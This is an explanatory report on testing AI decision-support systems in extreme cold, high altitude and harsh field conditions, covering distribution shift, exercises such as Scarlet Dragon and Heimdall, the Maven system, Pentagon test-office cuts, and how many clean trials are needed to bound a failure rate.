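# Testing AI decision-support systems in extreme cold, at high altitude and in other harsh field conditions

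## What is being tested, and what makes the conditions extreme

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a detection, forecast, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armies and mountain rescuers now use such software in deep cold and at high altitude, but its developers mostly evaluate it indoors, on stored data. This report covers ways to test how well the software works in harsh conditions, and the dispute over which of them deserve trust.

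In a hypothetical case, a brigade headquarters is operating in the interior of Alaska in February, with two feet of snow on the ground. Its drones send back more images than the staff can look through, so software sorts them, marks those that seem to show a vehicle, and suggests where to look next. An officer who has slept four hours then decides whether to send a patrol. Parts of this case are documented. Moerbe (2026), in *JPMRC 26-02 Coming of Age of the Arctic Combat Training Center*, describes a US Army exercise in which a brigade worked in up to 26 inches of snow and relied on digital systems, including Maven. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes Maven as an artificial intelligence tool that processes battlefield data, including imagery and full-motion video. In a more modest use documented around the Alaska exercises,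 a logistics team pooled maintenance records in Maven to find recurring breakdowns, according to DVIDS's *Precision Sustainment in the Arctic*. Moerbe gives no accuracy figure for any model, so the account doesn't show whether software like that in the hypothetical case would correctly identify vehicles in snow.

ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* describes a search of the north face of Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Alps. Drones took 2,600 images in five hours. Software went through them in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet of a man missing since September 2024. Decision support worked in this case, but one find doesn't show how often the same software would miss a helmet.

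### Benchmarks, exercises and operational tests

To measure the misses, a tester has to score the output against ground truth, an independent record of what was actually the case. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and known answers, which serve as the ground truth. Anyone can reuse it to compare systems.

*Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* describes one such benchmark. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) flew a small drone over northern Sweden, mostly in snow, and drew boxes by hand around 26,313 cars in 8,450 video frames. A program compares a detector's boxes with theirs. Recall is the share of the marked cars that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are cars. The ground truth is incomplete because the annotators could mark only the vehicles they could see. A car buried too deeply for them to notice never counts as a miss, even though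 it may be the one a rescue team most needs to find.

An exercise is a planned rehearsal of an operation by the people who would carry it out, held mainly to train them. An operational test is a trial with typical users in realistic conditions, designed to answer stated questions about a system. US law (as published on GovInfo) defines the military version as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use by typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. A National Academies glossary adds that such testing "assesses when and where the system will work".

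People use the words loosely. For example, Roth (2026) announced in *11th Airborne Division Prepares to Test Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the division would "test" its small drones on a large scale during the February exercise. Flying many drones in the cold will teach a unit something, but it is an operational test only if someone sets the question beforehand and keeps a record good enough to answer it.

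### A computed answer and a learned one

Most of the systems covered here are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from physical laws or fixed rules written into them. This difference matters a good deal for testing.

CoWEDA, the Cold Weather Ensemble Decision Aid, shows a leader how long soldiers can stay out in given clothing. *A digital tool for prevention and management of cold weather injuries* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The user enters the weather, the level of activity and the garments. The program models the body as six segments (head, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet), each with nested layers of core, muscle, fat and skin. Heat passes between the layers and out through the clothing, whose resistance the developers measured on heated manikins. A controller combines temperature signals from all over the body and compares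 the result with a threshold. The difference triggers shivering, sweating, or a narrowing or widening of the blood vessels. The program outputs a set of times, including the time until fingers, toes or bare skin cool to 5 °C, below which the risk of frostbite rises sharply, and the time until the core reaches 36 °C, the edge of hypothermia.

At −32 °C in a light wind, the frostbite time for bare skin is about 30 minutes in the ordinary wind-chill table. In CoWEDA, it is about 18, 24 or 36 minutes, depending on whether the rest of the body is dressed in mild, moderate or extreme cold-weather gear.

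The evidence behind these times is modest. Xu and colleagues compared predictions with measurements from 17 cold exposures, between 0 and −40 °C, in three studies of six, eight and four volunteers. Twelve of 18 predicted finger temperatures fell within one standard deviation of the measured average. The typical error for fingers was 3.3 °C, which counted as acceptable because it was smaller than the spread among the volunteers, 3.56 °C. That rule is lenient, because it becomes easier to pass the more the volunteers differ from one another. An error of about 3 °C also matters when the danger threshold is 5 °C. The developers point to the small samples, low wind and light work, and offer the tool for general guidance only. The U.S. Army Medical Research & Development Command's *Dressed to Survive* says the tool gives leaders "certainty", but 17 exposures are too few to support that claim.

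Still, a tester can reason about how the model will perform outside the tested conditions. The project began when the Air Force asked whether certain clothing would be adequate at −50 °F (about −46 °C), colder than any of the 17 exposures. The laws of heat transfer still hold at that temperature, so there is a physical reason to extrapolate, and a physiologist can say which assumption would fail first (perhaps the behaviour of blood vessels in the fingers, or the clothing values that the developers measured in a room at 20 °C). When feedback from the field exposed a gap in the treatment of socks, the researchers knew what to measure next.

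A learned image detector has no identifiable term for snow depth, even though its designers can inspect every number inside it. They know its accuracy only from trials on images, so their knowledge is limited to conditions roughly like those in the images.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

The standard name for the difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Write x for an input, such as a drone image, and y for the right answer, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The training pairs follow a probability distribution P(x, y), and the pairs in the field follow another, Q(x, y). If f is the system and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, then its average error in each setting is

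R_P(f) = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs drawn from P

R_Q(f) = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs drawn from Q

A benchmark whose images resemble the training data estimates R_P, but people using the system in the snow care about R_Q. Both distributions can be factored in the same way, as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y | x) describes the right answer for that input. A shift can change either factor.

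Suppose only the inputs change, so that Q(x) differs from P(x) but the relation between input and answer stays the same, as when a car is covered in snow but should still be labelled a car. A detector might find 90% of bare vehicles and 30% of snow-covered ones (invented figures). If 5% of the vehicles in the benchmark are snow-covered, its overall recall is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. In a valley where 80% are snow-covered, the same detector's recall drops to 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 30% = 42%. A tester could have predicted the lower figure without a field test by scoring snow-covered vehicles separately, but only if the benchmark included some.

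Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, produced nearly pure changes of this kind for a related task, spotting drones from the ground. They rendered the same synthetic street scenes in different seasons and in rain, fog and snow, keeping the camera and flight path fixed so that the right answers stayed the same. Weather is only one source of such changes. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, point out that vehicle detectors trained on one region can fail in another because of differences in road layout, vehicle types or camera angle.

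*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) notes that bad weather makes images both different from the training data and lower in quality. More training on snowy images can solve the first problem, but it cannot recover detail that the snow has covered.

The Nordic results illustrate the second problem more than the first. Mokayed and colleagues trained their detectors on 57% of the frames, so the training data included Swedish winter conditions. Even so, two common detectors, YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s, found only 33.7% and 22.4% of the marked cars in the test frames. The figures they quote for UAVDT, a drone dataset without extreme weather, give YOLOv5s a recall above 90%. The two datasets differ in many ways besides snow, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of snow. Recall in snow also depends on the detector. On the same Nordic data, *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini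 and colleagues, 2024) reports a recall of 62.5% for DETR, a detector of a different design, and 70.2% after refining it for the task.

In the other kind of shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). For example, a route planner trained on summer journeys might use a map's slopes, surfaces and widths to classify a valley as passable, and give the same answer in February, when the valley is closed. Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026) describes a similar problem with a military plan in Alaska. A brigade commander recalls having the plan "all mapped down", until a unit reached its position and found the snow up to his neck. The unit then had to move to the spot he had meant for his artillery. The account doesn't mention a learned system drawing up the plan, but one trained on the same map would have had no better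 grounds for caution.

This second kind is harder for a tester to detect. An alarm that detects unfamiliar inputs may well go off at a field of white mounds, but it will not go off at a map the system has seen many times. The result is a silent failure, a wrong, stale or incomplete output that looks normal to the user. Adding photographs of snow to a benchmark will not expose this failure either if the benchmark's reference answers date from July.

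The obvious fix is to also give the planner the season and the snow depth. The relation between inputs and correct answer is then stable again (this map, with this much snow, is impassable), and the remaining problem is unfamiliar inputs, which more data can fix. Whether a problem counts as a changed relation or as unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on which inputs the designers chose. It also depends on whether someone thought of the missing variable and has measured it since the last storm.

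### Five places where stress acts

Distribution shift is a problem for the model, but a headquarters also relies on sensors, devices, data links and people. The stresses that make a place extreme are cold, thin air, snow, fog, dust, darkness, heat, lost data links and lost satellite navigation. Most of them affect several parts of the system at once, including the model in some cases.

Fog, falling snow and dust obscure the camera's view of the ground, darkness reduces contrast, and ice can form on the lens. Hot ground can hide a warm body from a thermal camera. High wind may keep the drone from flying, leaving the system with no images to analyse. Lenhard and colleagues left lens droplets out of their renderings, so even a careful simulation of weather may omit its effects on the camera itself.

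Breaking Defense reports that tablets have cracked at around −40 degrees and that many drones last ten minutes or less at full throttle below −20 °F. Thin air gives propellers less to push against and carries less heat away from processors. Hot air makes cooling even harder.

A broken link can leave an hour-old map on the screen. Satellite terminals need a mostly clear view of the sky, so soldiers in Alaska cut holes in the camouflage nets over their command posts. Errors from losing satellite navigation are harder to notice, because the detector may correctly detect a vehicle in an image while the system places it in the wrong valley.

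The person using the system comes last in the chain and is exposed to nearly all of these conditions. Cold fingers lose dexterity well before they freeze, and Xu and colleagues note that cold also degrades mental performance. One soldier in Alaska got frostbite from baring a finger to use a tablet. Thin air leaves the brain short of oxygen, and darkness and digging snow reduce sleep. Every decision-support system relies on a person who can overrule it, and the weather that degrades its images also affects that person.

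Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when conditions differ from those its builders had in mind, and it has to be judged for the whole chain. Averages can be very misleading. Suppose each of the chain's five parts works on 95 days in 100. If the parts fail independently, the chain works on about 77 days (0.95⁵). If they all fail together because of storms on the same five days, the chain works on 95 days. That average is much higher, but the chain fails in every storm.

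Testers disagree about how to test these systems for extreme conditions. Some favour demanding field exercises, in which real units use every part of the chain in real weather. Advocates of independent operational tests reply that an exercise without stated questions and ground truth can't show how well a system works. Others prefer benchmarks and climatic chambers because they can set, measure and repeat the conditions, and they accept some loss of realism in return. All three groups have to decide what evidence would justify relying on a system in a place where hardly anyone has measured its performance.

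## The case for exercises as robustness tests

Supporters of exercises point out that stresses combine, so a tester who applies them one at a time will miss a fault that needs two together. The nine stresses that make a place extreme, from cold to lost satellite navigation, form 36 pairs and, if each is either present or absent, 512 combinations. Some can't occur, such as deep cold and great heat at the same time, but far more remain than any laboratory will test, and the count leaves out an opponent, tired staff and a generator that won't start. A brigade that spends two weeks in the field in February meets many combinations that nobody planned, roughly as often as it would in a war at that place and season.

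In the Norwegian Armed Forces' *Excercise Heimdall*, Colonel Vegard Flom, who directs NATO's cold-weather centre in Norway, says that nobody knows what the next conflict will look like, but that technology will probably matter in it and "must therefore be able to function in an extremely demanding environment". *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) quotes two American soldiers who value exercises for similar reasons. An air-defence operator likes Scarlet Dragon because he can push his equipment to its limits, and Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson praises it because it is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". Benson sees this as a strength, since a test plan can contain only the questions that someone has already thought of, though a professional tester would see it as a weakness.

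This view has some statistical support, because finding a fault takes only one occurrence, while estimating how often it happens takes many. Suppose a fault appears once in every 500 hours of use (an invented figure). If a hundred people each use the system for 20 hours, the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is 1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. The calculation assumes that the hours are independent and that whoever meets the fault notices it. The second assumption is more doubtful, because users may miss a silent failure even though they would notice a crash.

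### How Scarlet Dragon shaped Maven

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the US 18th Airborne Corps developed through the Scarlet Dragon exercise series. The software marks possible targets in imagery, then sends strike requests up the chain of command, where people approve or reject them.

Maven's detection software was in the field before the exercises began, and its first users soon found the kind of fault that supporters of exercises have in mind. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, describes it in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. American analysts in Somalia were using the new algorithms on drone video. The software assessed each frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked everything it could, and the analysts stopped using it.

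Such a detector could easily pass a benchmark that scores frames one by one. If it finds an object in 80% of frames, and the video runs at 30 frames a second, its recall looks respectable, but the mark disappears for six frames in every second (these figures are also invented). Maven's team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit among them. They then had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. Later the software picked out a man in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. All this happened on real operations, but people discover this kind of fault by working with the output, and an exercise lets them do that with less at stake.

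Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to St Clair. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) describes the first four live rounds. In December 2020 the corps showed that it could direct fire with the help of AI. The March 2021 round took on tasks that crossed service boundaries. Breaking Defense reported beforehand that the planned participants included Marine and Air Force jets, rocket launchers and commercial satellites. In June the corps doubled the number of units and platforms and tested whether the services' command systems could work together.

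The October round was the most ambitious of the four. Software searched imagery of 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for simulated targets, and aircraft were then to drop two bombs on them. Bad weather made the drop unsafe, so it did not go ahead. Colonel Melissa Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, still found the weather somewhat useful, because her team could use radar to try parts of the system in it. But the episode shows a weakness in the argument that exercises are realistic, because peacetime safety rules stop them in some of the weather that makes them worth holding.

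By the sixth round, in January and February 2023, the exercise covered ranges in four states and included NATO allies and, for the first time, the US Space Force. Fuentes (2023), in *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*, quotes an Air Force major, Joseph Hamilton, as saying that AI now extracted from a scan what a team would otherwise have had to measure, and that this significantly cut the time from detection to strike, though he gave no times.

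Much of the improvement came between exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to fit the exercises. The companies' engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. At times the programme gave several companies the same task, including computer vision, to compare their approaches. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme dropped some along the way. An Army observer, Major Adam Schinder, thought that frequent events let the corps take on small problems with less stress than in one large trial.

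In her account, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they went to the developers, who quickly improved it for a wider range of weather. This is the process that supporters describe, in which users catch a fault in real weather and people who can fix it are nearby. She also describes users switching algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

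It is harder to say how much this proves, because Probasco doesn't specify the weather, how much accuracy dropped or what it was after the repair. Her subject is how the corps organised and paid for the work, and she deliberately leaves out the details of a system still in use. She relied on interviews and on watching a development exercise in June 2023, and the corps was a partner in her project. Her account is good evidence that users can notice a weather fault and get it fixed, but it can't show how many such faults they missed.

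The task times are more precise. In a "digital target pass", the corps sends a possible target in digital form to the unit that will fire at it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, told a conference that this took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, in December 2020 and less than one minute by August 2024 (MeriTalk, 2024). Solsbury had claimed a cut of nearly 50% by October 2021, though officials withheld the actual times. If she was measuring the same task, the corps still needed more than six hours then.

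Probasco writes that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. She doesn't explain how the two workloads were made comparable. The Army aims to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

These figures measure speed and staffing but not accuracy, since a wrong target can also reach the guns in under a minute. The corps has presumably measured accuracy as well. Cogbill said that it retests its algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and always has a person who can override them, and Probasco names a contractor, MORSE Corporation, that tested the system continuously. None of those test results were published with the times.

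The war in Ukraine tested the AI harder than the exercises had. Early in 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, told Breaking Defense that the AI was "ready to fight tonight". A year later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the corps sent people to help run a targeting cell in Europe. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the AI wasn't very good in those first days, because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The staff collected more satellite imagery and pressed the technology companies for better algorithms, which they retrained overnight using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

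Four rounds on the American east coast had therefore not made the software ready for a Ukrainian winter. An exercise is realistic only for the place and season in which it happens, and North Carolina is a poor stand-in for snow-covered steppe. Supporters can fairly reply that the repair was fast because of the exercises, where soldiers and engineers had spent more than a year learning to work this way. That reply would be stronger if anyone had published the software's accuracy before and after that night.

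Later rounds have moved from the algorithms towards the rest of the chain. In December 2025 the corps combined helicopter and drone tracks from several kinds of radar into one shared picture. The round that began on 30 March 2026 added commercial data and had soldiers plan for more than 14 days of continuous combat. It also covered intermittent data links and an opponent who hunts for radio emissions. Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) reports that Benson was testing which route large data streams should take first and which routes should serve as fallbacks if it fails.

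Major Brandon Rose, an operations officer at the corps, said that the round exposed several problems in moving data to and from TITAN, a new Army ground station that combines intelligence from many sources. He also described logistics reports that are inaccurate and 18 to 24 hours old by the time they reach the corps. A recommendation based on such a report would be a silent failure that no image benchmark could catch. The exercise is classified, so Rose and Benson couldn't share its details.

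The corps itself no longer relies on the exercise alone. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes how, a month before the September 2026 round, the corps tested counter-drone sensors one at a time against representative drones to learn what each could detect, track and identify before combining them. That earlier test was close to a benchmark.

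### A planning aid at Fort Irwin

Realistic exercises are especially appealing for testing software that drafts plans, because there is no answer key to check a plan against. COA-GPT, short for Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer, is an experimental planning aid from the Army Research Laboratory. Leaders sketch what they want on a shared map, and generative AI produces options for them to compare. The laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in the California desert, from 17 to 29 July 2026.

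According to the Army's account, which DVIDS published on the last day, the aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that it makes planners "faster, more efficient, and more effective". He also says that a major scientific hurdle is conveying intent clearly to machines when the soldiers involved are spread across many places. An exercise is a good way to test this, because a misunderstanding between two headquarters may surface only when both try to act on the same plan.

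The Army's account mentions soldiers' feedback but doesn't report what they said. It gives no planning times from the event, no error rate and no comparison with a staff that worked without the aid. Even without an answer key, a second staff could have planned the same operation by hand, and experienced officers could have judged both plans without knowing which was which. The account also doesn't discuss how the July desert heat affected the equipment or its users.

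### Cold and high-altitude exercises

Flom's centre organised Heimdall in northern Norway from 9 to 26 February 2026, with 13 military departments and 26 companies. The Norwegian Armed Forces call it a "dedicated innovation arena" rather than a traditional field exercise. Participants tried to connect systems on land, at sea, in the air and under water, and to merge their data, including records of unit locations.

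A decision-support system depends on those connections, which are hard to make work in northern Norway in February. The official account says the centre is proud to have advanced cold-weather capability and cooperation between allies, but it doesn't name any learned system or give an error rate or a comparison.

Software has a more definite role in Task Force X-Arctic, a NATO project to watch the North Atlantic and the Arctic with networks of uncrewed vehicles. According to *NATO's Drone Network Faces Arctic Winter* (Teige, 2026), a commander is meant to set objectives, priorities and an acceptable level of risk. The software would assign suitable sensors and vehicles, share what they find and change the assignments as conditions change. It is a borderline case of decision support because it makes many small choices itself, within limits set by a person.

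NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which leads the project, reports that the first trials took place in Iceland in June and July 2026. CMRE, the NATO research centre that runs the technical work, combined sea and air vehicles with new sensors there and tried equipment from small companies such as Iceland's Hefring Marine and Finland's Kelluu. A robotics exercise in Portugal followed in September, with a wider mix of equipment. By 1 December the work had moved to northern Norway, with systems fitted out for polar use and links between four locations on two continents.

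The boldest claim came at the launch in June, when the research centre's director, Eric Pouliquen, said that the project was "delivering real capability in real Arctic conditions" (NATO, 2026). Iceland in June has almost no darkness and little ice, and NATO has planned the full demonstration for the summer of 2027. The Norwegian phase therefore matters most for deep cold. Teige notes that Norway's defence research establishment counts wind, icing and terrain among the main difficulties for drones in the country.

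NATO had published no performance results from that phase when Teige wrote, and what it will publish is uncertain. NATO Allied Command Transformation says the trials should validate standards, connectivity, data-sharing and "platform performance". A network could do well on all of these and still send the wrong drone to the wrong place, and the trials could miss such errors unless someone also scores the software's choices.

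In July 2025, the Indian Army's Trishakti Corps held the Divya Drishti exercise in East Sikkim, in the Himalayas. Troops connected drones and ground systems, including sensors that use AI, to command centres over a secure network. India Today NE's *Army tests AI, drones and surveillance tech in East Sikkim high-altitude drill* says that information arrived almost instantly. Lieutenant General Zubin Minwalla, who commands the corps, called the exercise "a great success" and said that it had tested the technology in realistic conditions. A visiting general from Army headquarters reviewed the systems, but his findings aren't public. The article gives no figures for delay, detections or false alarms, so the claim of success rests on the judgment of the officer whose own troops carried out the drill. Because the exercise took place in midsummer, it tested altitude more than severe cold.

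*空中慧眼、钢铁铠甲，高原作战变身"智能"打法*, by Zhang, Cai and Han (2026), gives the fullest description of a single detection. It covers a drill that a brigade of China's 77th Group Army held on a high plateau. The article ran in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, and a commercial news site reposted it on 30 November. Blowing sand had cut visibility to less than 500 metres, night made the search harder, and scouts on the ground couldn't see behind a hill where an ambush seemed likely. The commanders sent up a drone with an infrared camera and recognition software. It detected faint heat from people hidden among the rocks, marked three suspected positions and sent back their coordinates. The troops then surrounded and captured the hidden men.

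The conditions were harsh for soldiers but may have been less so for the software, because cold rock at night makes a good background for a warm body, and infrared light can pass through some dust that blocks visible light. A reconnaissance officer, Yang Xianlin, said that searching such a spot used to take at least three teams and nearly two hours. He didn't say how long the drone took, so the two times can't be compared.

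Another figure in the article fails a simple check. Engineers destroyed eight unexploded shells in an hour with a laser, which the article calls more than four times as efficient as the old method. The old method took nearly 20 minutes a shell, or about three shells an hour, so the laser was about 2.7 times as fast. The article also reports that the drone marked three positions, but not how many of them were occupied or how many hidden men it missed. The brigade could probably have counted both, because the organisers of a drill usually know where the opposing side is hiding.

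## The case that exercises are demonstrations, not tests

A professional tester would call the drill on the Chinese plateau a demonstration. The software found hidden men once, which does not show how often it would do so again or whether a soldier watching the same infrared picture would have done as well. Before testers accept an event as evidence on such points, they want a question set in advance, ground truth, a comparison, repeated trials and an evaluator with no stake in the result.

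### What a test needs

Setting a test's question in advance keeps people from choosing it after they see the results. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional method, in which the office in charge of a programme writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and the decision points that depend on the results. For a detector in Alaska, a threshold might be finding at least 80% of the vehicles in view when visibility is below half a mile.

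Without a threshold, observers can look back and pick out whatever went well. Suppose an exercise tracks 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to improve through luck alone. The chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chief Warrant Officer Benson likes Scarlet Dragon because it has no set deliverables, but that also makes it easier to mistake luck for success.

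The main official guidance on ground truth is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model to a training set, tune it on a validation set and share a test set with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. This set shares no examples with the other three, must represent operational use, and includes examples unlike the training data to show how the model performs when conditions change.

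An exercise is a good source of examples that no developer has seen, but there are no correct answers to check the system's output against unless someone records where every vehicle actually was. The results may also come from more than one version of the model. If engineers improve a detector on the Wednesday of an exercise, Tuesday's results describe a version that is no longer in use. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, including during the test.

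The manual also addresses the supporters' best point, that stresses combine. It suggests judging whether test data are adequate partly by whether they include the combinations of conditions found in the field. It also names combinatorial testing, in which testers systematically cover the interactions between conditions. If a tester could switch the nine stresses on and off at will, just six well-chosen runs would cover every pair in all four states (both present, both absent, or either one alone). In practice some pairs are impossible, one run per pair is little evidence, and a fault that needs three stresses together could still go undetected. Even so, testers have more options than applying stresses one at a time or relying on the weather to combine them.

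The 18th Airborne Corps made its target passes far faster between 2020 and 2024, but in those years its soldiers also gained practice, and the corps worked on its data links and procedures. The faster times reflect the combined effect of these changes and the software. A comparison with a second team doing the same task without the software would have helped to show how much the software contributed.

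Testers also have to choose what to compare. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its operational performance. A detector with better recall could lead to worse decisions if it floods the staff with marks, as Maven's did in Somalia. Under the manual, testers therefore evaluate people and software together, including whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

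The testers have not met this standard themselves. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's testing of AI as largely "ad hoc and bespoke", with no standard, repeatable process. One speaker conceded that the service's testers had no classical training for the job. The committee also saw a deeper difficulty in knowing what requirements to test against when the software's behaviour may change as it takes in more data.

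The testers also no longer believe that a single large trial is enough. The Air Force traditionally tested an aircraft against its specification, then tested it in realistic use, then fielded it. The committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI because a fielded model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and will need retraining and retesting. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wrote in its fiscal 2024 report that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test the complexity of AI models. In December 2025 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, urged the Pentagon to involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback.

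This looks a good deal like Scarlet Dragon's 90-day cycle. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone scores the rounds, and against what.

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the procedures for testing them are not yet mature. COA-GPT, the planning aid that the Army took to Fort Irwin, uses generative AI, so its developers could not have taken a test procedure from the manual.

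### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Everyone who reported success in the exercises described so far had some stake in it, as commander, developer or organiser. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) so that someone without such a stake would judge the results. It did so in 1983, after soldiers' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in testing, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The office reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The services run their own tests, while DOT&E sets policy, oversees the tests of major programmes and gives its own assessment.

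On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

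The cut removed about half of the people in post, but about three quarters of authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30 according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The posts listed by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 before the order, then 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

The recovery to 45 posts was uneven. The cyber programme fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. Land and expeditionary warfare, the area most likely to cover the equipment a brigade carries in Alaska, fell from 19 to four and has regained one. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

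The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, or some outside their expertise, and that faults were now more likely to reach troops undocumented. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the order halted a support contract.

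In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The National Academies found that the Air Force had added software like Maven to existing systems outside the usual acquisition process, so such software could already bypass these tests.

The counts of posts and programmes are solid. The evidence of harm is weaker, because much of it comes from interviews with staff who had just lost colleagues, and Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade gives a more positive account, writing that the office continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations", though the report's chapter on resources says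 that the department must invest in testers with AI and data skills.

Outsiders now find it harder to judge who is right because, by 31 July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Readers need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for a list of faults, but many of these reports had been public for years. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has put copies online.

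Congress has pushed back through the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how its staff matched its workload. For now, the office that would independently assess a decision aid in the cold has about half its former civilian posts, according to GAO's table.

### How many clean trials are enough

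Even a perfect record from an honest judge proves little if it is short. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent, so one result gives no hint of the next. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes all n of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is 0.05 or less, a system that bad would produce a clean record at most one time in 20. Statisticians then say that the clean record excludes a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence. (This describes how seldom the method would be fooled. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good.) Solving for the number of trials gives

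n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To exclude a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 trials without a failure. Excluding 1% takes 299 trials, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. Roughly, n trials without a failure exclude rates above 3/n.

These figures assume that no trial fails. If the tester allows for one failure, the number of trials required rises from 59 to 93. A single success excludes only failure rates of 95% or more, so the search that found men on a plateau and the one that found a helmet on Monviso each establish no more than that about the software's reliability.

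In a large exercise, software that analyzes drone video for ten days may make hundreds of detections, but this doesn't solve the problem because the formula assumes independent trials. Detections on the same day share the weather, snow depth and sun angle, and often the same few vehicles and drone crew. If the detector can handle one day's conditions, it will probably be right all day.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a larger set of related ones. Let n be the number of detections, m the number per day and r the correlation between the outcomes of two detections on the same day. When r is 0, the day makes no difference. When r is 1, all of a day's detections succeed or fail together. Then

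effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In an invented example, a system makes 300 detections over ten days, 30 a day, with no failures and a correlation of r = 0.3 between results from the same day. Dividing 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7 gives an effective sample size of about 31. At 95% confidence, these results exclude only failure rates above about 9%, whereas 300 independent successes would have excluded a rate of 1%.

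Adding days to the exercise would help much more than adding drones. Going from 30 to 1,000 detections a day would raise the total to 10,000 but increase the effective sample size only from 31 to 33, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of days divided by r. Twenty days at 30 detections a day would give an effective sample size of 62 and a bound of just under 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% at the same daily rate would take 97 days.

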